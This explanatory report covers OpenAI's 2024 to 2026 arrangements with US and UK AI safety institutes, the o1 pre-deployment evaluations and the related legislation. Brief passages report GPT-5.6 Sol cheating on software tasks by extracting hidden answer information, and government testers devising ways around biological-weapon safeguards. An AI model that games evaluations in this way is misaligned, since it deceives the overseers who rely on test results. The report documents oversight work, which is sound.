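# OpenAI's 2024 dealings with governments and AI safety institutes

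## How did OpenAI come to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its models?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, reached several understandings with governments in the second half of 2024. In August it signed an agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examine its major models before their public release. US AISI and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 model. The company also backed three bills in the US Senate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described what he wanted from the US government in a *Washington Post* op-ed in July 2024, and OpenAI followed with an "economic blueprint" in January 2025. All of these dealings raise the question of how far OpenAI accepted outside checks and kept the right to decline them.

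Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate such a model before its developer releases it. They may check, for instance, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In 2024, no US or British law required OpenAI to let a government test its models this way.

### The two institutes and the promises of 2023

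Both institutes date from November 2023, when the British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) there, and the UK government counted OpenAI among the institute's supporters. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled that the responsible department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

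The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST formally established it in February 2024 to carry out work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, directed it. In April, the US and UK institutes agreed to work together on testing.

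Neither institute could compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Hogarth noted in May 2024 that Britain had introduced no new AI legislation. Congress had not established the US institute in law either, though one of the bills OpenAI later endorsed would have done so. The institute therefore depended on whoever was president. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026.

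OpenAI had made promises to governments before either institute existed. In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. It was still unclear what the companies would share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). On 21 July OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, but not that a government agency would be among the testers.

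The Bletchley summit produced a third understanding on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session had agreed, political leaders and companies including OpenAI "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after deployment. Developers had a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", and governments recognized that they had an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries". No company committed to giving a model to any institute. Because OpenAI is an American developer, the wording also suggested that this role would fall to the US government more than the UK's for its models.

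The British government's press release described the plan in stronger terms, as a move away from leaving judgments about safety solely to the companies. Sunak announced that developers and governments had committed to work together on testing new models before release.

### The access dispute of spring 2024

Politico reported the following spring that most of the companies were not doing so. Summarizing the story in its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share models with the UK institute before deployment, and that only London-based Google DeepMind had given access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute.

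In May, Hogarth gave a more favorable account, saying the institute had already tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies on such tests since Bletchley. He did not name the model or its developer, so his account is compatible with Politico's and does not show that OpenAI had given access.

Whether OpenAI had broken its word depends on which promise is meant. The Bletchley statement made no commitment specific enough to break. The June 2023 promise of "early or priority access" was more definite, and if Politico was right, OpenAI had fallen short of it. But the public knew of that promise mainly through Sunak's description, and no terms had been published on timing or on which models it covered.

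Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic gave the model to the UK institute, which tested it and shared the results with the US institute, MeriTalk reported. One round of tests could therefore inform both governments about a developer's model.

### The senators' letter and Altman's answer

OpenAI's conduct came under scrutiny at the same time. Several safety researchers had left, including Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future, more capable systems. According to The Decoder, he said publicly that the company put product releases ahead of safety. The press also reported that OpenAI had rushed its GPT-4o model through safety testing in a week.

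On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman about these reports. They asked twelve questions, several of them about promises OpenAI had already made, and requested answers by 13 August. They asked whether OpenAI would honor its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, citing a *Fortune* article that reported it never had. They also asked whether it could confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, which bar staff from criticizing the company, and how it planned to meet its commitments to the White House.

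In question nine, the senators asked whether OpenAI would commit to making "its next foundation model" available to US agencies for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers use to build other products.) In a footnote, they cited Politico's article on the British dispute, in which the UK government had reportedly failed to get this kind of access.

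Altman responded publicly on 1 August, twelve days before the deadline. He wrote on X that OpenAI had been working with the US institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next foundation model. The post also addressed two of the senators' other questions. VentureBeat, which covered it alongside their letter, reported that Altman reaffirmed the 20 percent pledge and pointed to changes in the non-disparagement policy. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* mentioned the similar pledge to Britain a year earlier.

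Altman promised less than the senators had asked for. They wanted agencies to be able to review and assess the model. Altman said the purpose was to advance "the science of AI evaluations", which is a research aim, and did not suggest that the institute's findings would affect whether OpenAI released a model.

The negotiations probably began before the senators' letter. Only ten days after it, Altman described work already under way, and NIST had previously hinted at talks with leading developers. The senators may have hastened Altman's announcement, and they gave him a reason to make it before an agreement was signed.

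### The agreement of 29 August 2024

Four weeks later the institute announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. An MOU is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and it is normally not legally binding. The public terms come from NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which describes both companies' agreements in the same words. NIST said the planned evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on the voluntary commitments developers had made to the White House.

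Each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" both before and after their public release. This went further than Altman's post, which concerned a single model. Access after release matters because a developer can change a model or its safeguards after launch, and because testers may need more time than the launch schedule allows. NIST did not define a major model or say how long before a release the institute would get access, or in what form.

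The institute and the companies would jointly study how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. This research was needed because government testers had few settled methods in 2024. The participants at Bletchley had called comprehensive evaluation "a complex technical challenge".

The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest possible safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes could therefore pool their staff and compare results, and OpenAI gained a single channel to both. NIST did not announce any requirement that OpenAI act on the suggestions or reply to them.

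Kelly called the agreements "just the start". Altman welcomed the arrangement on X and said it was important for testing to happen "at a national level".

NIST did not publish the memoranda. A spokesperson told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW that the agency was withholding them because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*). A memorandum might describe unreleased products or the security arrangements around them, which would justify some secrecy, though not obviously for every clause. In the same year the Department of Energy published its own memorandum with the Commerce Department on AI safety work, including the forms of collaboration the two departments intended, but the comparison is limited because no company was a party to that agreement.

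Neither NIST nor OpenAI appears to have released the text of the 2024 agreement, which a newer one has since replaced. In May 2026 the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disclosed in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

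NIST did not set out a minimum testing period, a duty to publish results or a power to delay a release in either its 2024 or its 2026 announcement. The unpublished texts may cover some of these points. On the public terms alone, OpenAI could have released a model the day after handing it over.

The federal government has since created a separate scheme that does mention a time period. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before anyone else received them. The order guarantees testers no minimum. This description comes from *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework's text. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information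 on AI Testing Framework*.

### The arguments over a voluntary agreement

Supporters of the agreement could point to its speed. The institute was six months old and had no statutory powers, so waiting for Congress would have meant no federal access to the next models, perhaps for years. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company hoped the collaboration would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". There was also a case for learning how to test models before writing tests into law, since legislators might have chosen a poor procedure in 2024. Hogarth had made a similar point about Britain, warning that premature regulation could damage innovation.

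Cooperation can also give testers help that would be hard to specify in a statute, even though Congress could order a company to hand over a model. OpenAI later said it gave the UK institute access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. Its engineers also did custom work to support the tests. This is good evidence that a willing developer can give deep access, but it offers little evidence of what a developer would do if a test threatened an important launch.

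Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted the memorandum with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that carried penalties for violations. OpenAI had written to California lawmakers with concerns about the bill, and the state legislature finished passing it on the day NIST announced the agreements. Jackson read Altman's remark about the national level as a dig at the bill. On that reading, the agreement also served as an argument that states had no need to impose their own rules because federal testing was under way. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) likewise set the announcement against the growing push for regulation. The timing fits Jackson's reading but cannot establish why OpenAI signed.

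Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, called the agreement a significant step but thought its effectiveness still unproven, given what had happened with the comparable understanding in Britain. The comparison is imperfect because the American agreement was signed by one company and one agency and covered access both before and after release, whereas the Bletchley statement had assigned no company a specific task. OpenAI could still withdraw from either without legal penalty.

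A voluntary scheme also covers only the developers that join it. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, about twenty months after the first two. In the meantime, a company that agreed to testing could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same, and it could lose customers if it accepted a delay. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safety measures of every developer, had already called for comprehensive legislation in *US Senators Demand AI Safety Disclosure From OpenAI* (2024), its response to the senators' letter.

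The secrecy of the agreement's text weakens the case for it more than the fact that it was voluntary does. There was no penalty for a breach, so the main pressure on OpenAI to keep its word was the embarrassment of being seen to break it. Politico could embarrass the companies in 2024 because Sunak had publicly announced what they were supposed to do. If OpenAI had given the US institute a model too late for serious testing, outsiders would have had no published deadline to hold it to.

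## What did government testers find in OpenAI's models, and how has the testing changed since?

The fullest public record of how early access worked in practice comes from the joint American and British test of o1 in late 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. It released a preview version in September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. On 18 December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report on their tests, and NIST published a shorter account, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the same day.

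### How the institutes tested o1

The institutes had "a limited period of access" to o1 before its release, but did not disclose how long it lasted. Each ran its own tests, which together covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. For comparison, they also tested four "reference models" that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 did no better than these, its release would add little to what a malicious user could already get.

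In most of the tests, o1 worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of steps with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replied with a command. The program ran the command in an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit on steps or time.

The early version of o1 was bad at this exchange, making mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so it could fail a task it was otherwise able to solve. Staff therefore began with trial runs on a set of development tasks, read the records by hand, and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran the full set of tests, found some remaining faults, returned to the development tasks to reduce them, and ran the full set again. The published results come from that last run.

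The repairs may not have fixed all the faults in the early version of o1 that was tested. In one British exercise, where the agent had to notice when its tools were faulty, o1 succeeded in 24 percent of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73 percent. o1's lower score may owe more to the early version's faults than to a lack of ability. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

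They shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the cybersecurity tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

### The cybersecurity results

Several of the scores use Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@10 suits hacking tasks because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can try again if it hasn't. Pass@1 is the average success rate for a single attempt.

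| Test | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 security challenges (Pass@10) | US | 45% | 35% |
| Security tasks, "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Security tasks, "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | UK | 36% (46% in one summary) | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (average score) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (Pass@1) | UK | 50% | 67% |
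| General reasoning (Pass@1) | UK | 57% | 58% |

Cybench is a public collection of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each challenge, the player must find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. o1 solved 18 of the 40, while o1-preview and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 14.

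The standard errors on these scores are about 8 percentage points, which is how far a score would typically move if the institute repeated the test with another 40 challenges of the same kind. One standard error either side gives 37 to 53 percent for o1 and 27 to 43 percent for the best reference models. These ranges overlap, so the ten-point gap alone does not establish that o1 was better at such challenges.

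All the models faced the same 40 challenges, so their results can be compared challenge by challenge. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, and it solved four more than each of its two nearest rivals. If two equally able models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four by chance one time in eight, so this is some evidence that o1 was better, but not strong evidence.

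o1 solved three challenges that no reference model solved, all in cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

o1 did not repeat its lead in the British tests. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which its own and outside experts had written privately, partly to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill it demanded. The "apprentice" level, for example, meant one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. o1 scored below the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both main levels, though UK AISI considered o1's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities to be within the margin of error of the best reference models.

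The institutes published two different success rates for o1 on the apprentice tasks. The summary of the cybersecurity chapter gives 46 percent, level with the best reference model, but the results section gives 36 percent. NIST also used 36 percent in its overview, so that is probably the intended figure. It is still odd, because there were 13 apprentice tasks and solving five would give 38 percent. On either figure, o1 did not beat the best model already available.

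### The biology and machine-learning results

For biology, US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical research skills. They covered DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), cloning procedures (33), laboratory protocols (108), and the figures (181) and tables (244) in research papers. PhD-level biologists had already taken the test, and o1 did worse than they did on four of the sets and about as well on the tables. Its scores were generally similar to those of the best reference models.

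The results depended a good deal on the form of the test. When o1 could use software for handling sequences, it came close to the experts on the sequence questions. The same software made little difference to its single answers on cloning, but o1 matched the experts there when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. Scores generally fell when the testers removed the answer options from 200 sequence questions, though many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

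US AISI and UK AISI could not say how such scores translated into real risks, because they had no studies of whether the model helped people do the relevant laboratory work. UK AISI also ran biology tests but chose not to publish the findings "at this time", and gave no reason. Withholding details that might help someone make a weapon can be justified, but without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the British results were more worrying than the American ones.

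US AISI's machine-learning tests measured whether o1 could do some of the work of AI developers. In nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection, an agent had to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. US AISI set the starting model's performance at 0 percent and the best human result at 100 percent. o1 averaged 48 percent and the best reference model 49 percent. When only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, o1 scored 81 percent and o1-preview 78 percent, again too close to show which was better.

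UK AISI's own machine-learning tasks were much harder for every model. o1 and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet each succeeded in 2 percent of attempts. o1 was well behind Claude in software engineering, but it did better than all the reference models on a set of questions that required searching the web.

### Why the results were not a verdict on safety

The institutes stated that nobody should read the results as showing whether a system "is safe or appropriate for release". This warning reflected the limits of the tests as well as legal caution. The institutes had measured what o1 could do in a few areas, using a version without all the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one. The results therefore did not show how often the released product would refuse a harmful request, how many people would try to misuse it, or what else would stand in their way.

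Low scores did not prove that the models were safe either. The institutes spent much less on each task than a person would have been paid to do it, and more attempts or better software might have raised the scores. UK AISI said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

One criticism of such tests is that they are too short. The institutes largely conceded this, writing that longer tests with more resources would allow clearer conclusions. Another is that they come too late. OpenAI received findings before the launch, which gave it some opportunity to respond, but the public and Congress could not read them until 13 days after the launch.

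The institutes did not report any change that OpenAI made to o1 because of their findings, and nothing in the published terms of the 2024 memorandum obliged it to make one. Critics can also object, then, that the tests had no consequences. But o1 performed much like models already on the market, so the findings gave little reason to delay it, and the case cannot show what OpenAI would have done after an alarming result.

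NIST justified the exercise mainly as a way to make later evaluations more precise and reliable. The biology tests support this, because they showed how much a score could change with the tools and the format of the questions. Government staff also gained experience with an unreleased model. The exercise had clear value as research, which was the purpose Altman had emphasized when he announced the arrangement, but it was a weak check on the release itself.

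### Repeated testing in 2025

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios, people expected CAISI to turn from safety toward speeding up AI development, but it continued to test models.

The o1 tests measured the model's abilities once, shortly before its launch. In 2025 the US and British institutes also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's products and safeguards and reported them to the company, and the British institute tested again after the fixes. These details come from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

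CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and kept testing it after its July release. The tests found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

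In May, UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Testing continued through GPT-5's release in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of the systems that detect misuse.

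UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, its testers needed sophisticated methods to get around them, and developing those methods set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, including inside information and immunity from account bans. These advantages helped them find flaws sooner, but make it hard to judge how likely an outsider would have been to find the same flaws.

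This kind of testing addresses much of the complaint that government tests have no consequences, because companies can repair flaws in safeguards and OpenAI has a commercial interest in doing so. A finding that a model is too capable to release safely would be harder to act on, and OpenAI's account describes no such finding. The company wrote that continuing work could "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

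### The government's larger role in 2026

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow developers to give testers models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse requests. OpenAI's renegotiated memorandum is unpublished, so it is unclear whether it has the same provision.

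President Trump's executive order of 2 June then called for the voluntary framework for early government access. The release of GPT-5.6 later that month gave an early indication of how such access could work. OpenAI first offered the model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* (2026). The preview began in late June, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

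A government request therefore delayed the general release of an OpenAI model, though only by about two weeks. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) presented the delay as a concession by the company. OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse, because the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models over their hacking abilities, as Hiscott and colleagues noted.

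The public has learned much less about the government's tests of GPT-5.6 than about its tests of o1. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September, CBS News reported that the administration had still not published the testing framework.

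Private testers filled some of the gap. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's unedited reasoning. METR found that the model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

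Some outside experts doubted that testing was keeping up. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), a former White House science official, argued that AI systems' capabilities were growing faster than the ability to check them. Taylor wanted standardized tests that anyone could inspect. The o1 report came closer to this than the unpublished work of 2026 because it listed the results for each Cybench challenge.

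### The dispute over independence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

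Two former officials told the Associated Press in November about the staff's informal reporting to the White House. Critics of the arrangement feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

The second argument has some force because the center is weak. ABC News reported that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, and in 2026 it also called for mandatory evaluations. But more money would not guarantee that the center could publish a finding that embarrassed the White House or a company the White House favored.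 Outsiders have little way to detect interference because there are no recent reports to compare.

### Private auditors and assessors

The administration has also asked the companies to arrange their own checks. On the day of the "super intelligence" order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

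OpenAI followed in November with a pilot program in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get the same access as employees. The pilot appeared much more restrictive than he had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

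In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the program as meeting the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had pledged.

In early December the six companies agreed on dates to carry out the accord. Each is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls a month later. The companies can still withdraw, and they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

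## Which AI bills did OpenAI support in 2024, and which did it oppose?

On 30 July 2024, OpenAI endorsed three bills in the US Senate. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, named them in a LinkedIn post: the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act. Three weeks later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed legal duties on developers of the largest models.

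In May 2024, OpenAI endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill that would have banned purposely misleading AI-generated material about federal candidates in political advertisements, according to Axios' *OpenAI endorses bill banning deceptive AI in election ads* (2024). The ban would have been binding, but it concerned political advertising, not the development or release of models.

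### The three Senate bills

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) was the bill that concerned testing. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, led the bill, which would have given US AISI the statutory authorization it lacked. Makanju wrote that OpenAI had "consistently supported the mission of the institute" (Watson, 2024, *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*).

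The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) before reporting it to the full Senate. The rewritten text would have given NIST 90 days to establish the institute, which would have helped companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute would have based its own assessments on information that was public or that companies had volunteered. The original text had also listed regular "benchmarking and capability evaluations" among the institute's functions, including red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Under the rewritten text, the institute would only have been "supporting" red-teaming.

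The bill also provided for testbeds, facilities where researchers can run rigorous and repeatable tests. The Commerce and Energy departments would have set these up with the national laboratories, using classified facilities if necessary. The departments would have prioritized security problems such as a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Companies that sell foundation models would have had "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them under the program. The program would have ended after seven years.

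The section on the institute gave its director no new enforcement authority, and the section on testbeds did not require anyone to disclose anything. OpenAI could have declined every test, or taken part and released the model regardless of what the testers found. A participating company would have decided which of its material was confidential. That material would have been exempt from freedom-of-information requests and visible only to the company and the institute.

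The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thought the exemption was reasonable for information that companies volunteer. But in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), it asked for an exception that would let the AI safety institute share findings that mattered to national security. Without one, the safety institute might have found it harder to work with other agencies, such as the National Security Agency, whose specialists helped it test o1. The nonprofit also expected that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit what the safety institute could achieve.

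The other two bills dealt with research and training. The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would have established the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students, under the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) would have paid for scholarships, fellowships and AI centers at community colleges, and aimed to train a million workers in AI-related fields by 2028. These summaries come from McKay's *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*.

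None of the three bills would have required OpenAI to test a model or withhold one. McKay suggested that the company might be trying to build public trust and avoid stricter laws later, and warned that its involvement could lead to rules that favor established companies. That warning does not fit these bills well, since they would have imposed no compliance costs on smaller rivals, and the CREATE AI Act would have given outside researchers resources they lacked.

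### What became of the Senate bills

Both companies and safety advocates wanted Congress to authorize the institute. On 29 July 2024, the day before Makanju's post, more than 45 organizations wrote to the leaders of the Commerce Committee. They warned that without such a body the United States risked "ceding leadership to other countries" in developing AI standards and tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Watson reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed a letter of support that day.

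The committee had pulled S. 4178 from a session in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*, but approved it on 31 July. It was one of ten AI bills the committee advanced. Mintz, another law firm, judged in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that none was likely to pass, because Congress had so little time left in an election year. The best chance was for Senate leaders to attach some of them to a spending or defense bill that had to pass by the end of the year.

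S. 4178 lapsed because it had not passed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after Cantwell filed the committee's rewritten text on 18 December. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals at Georgetown University, now lists the bill as defunct in *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act lapsed with the same Congress.

A 2024 House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would also have given the institute's work a basis in law, under a center with a different name and $10 million for its first year. But it would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company based on information that company had given the center. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky" because officials might learn of an urgent danger and be unable to act on it. The Senate bill that OpenAI endorsed gave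 companies less protection.

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill, S. 3952, on 26 February 2026, and it was referred to the Commerce Committee the same day, according to U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would now authorize CAISI, as the institute was by then called, and its standards would still be voluntary. The new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan and the center's "pro-innovation rebranding", according to Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

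In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much broader proposal than S. 4178. It would put CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent organization to check that they followed it. The auditors would, however, measure each company against its own plan.

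In exchange, the proposal would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this would turn the present floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". A House Democratic commission on AI also declined to support the draft, saying it could not be the basis for productive talks. Authorization had supporters in both parties and in industry in 2024, but pairing it with preemption has made it part of a more divisive bargain.

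Neither S. 3952 nor the House draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the center, now called CAISSI, still lacks authorization. The House draft would also formally establish the research resource from the CREATE AI Act and fund AI education through the NSF. The aims of all three bills OpenAI endorsed are therefore still before Congress in some form.

### What SB 1047 would have required

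SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some models built on them. The final text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

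The bill would have required a developer, before training such a model, to be able to shut it down completely and to publish a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer could have redacted the protocol to protect trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

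An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. A court could also have awarded damages or issued an injunction.

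SB 1047 would have had developers test their own models, as OpenAI had already promised to do, but it would also have made them answerable in court for how carefully they did so. It did not require them to give any government a model to test.

### Kwon's letter and the replies

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) asked for federal rules instead. Kwon supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but argued that the risks the bill addressed, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He said federal agencies had the expertise and could deal with other countries. If states competed with those agencies for the few available experts, he wrote, the result would be "a less effective and more fragmented policy".

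Kwon's other main argument was economic. He said a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the country's lead over China, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI, had written in her own letter that she rarely commented on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

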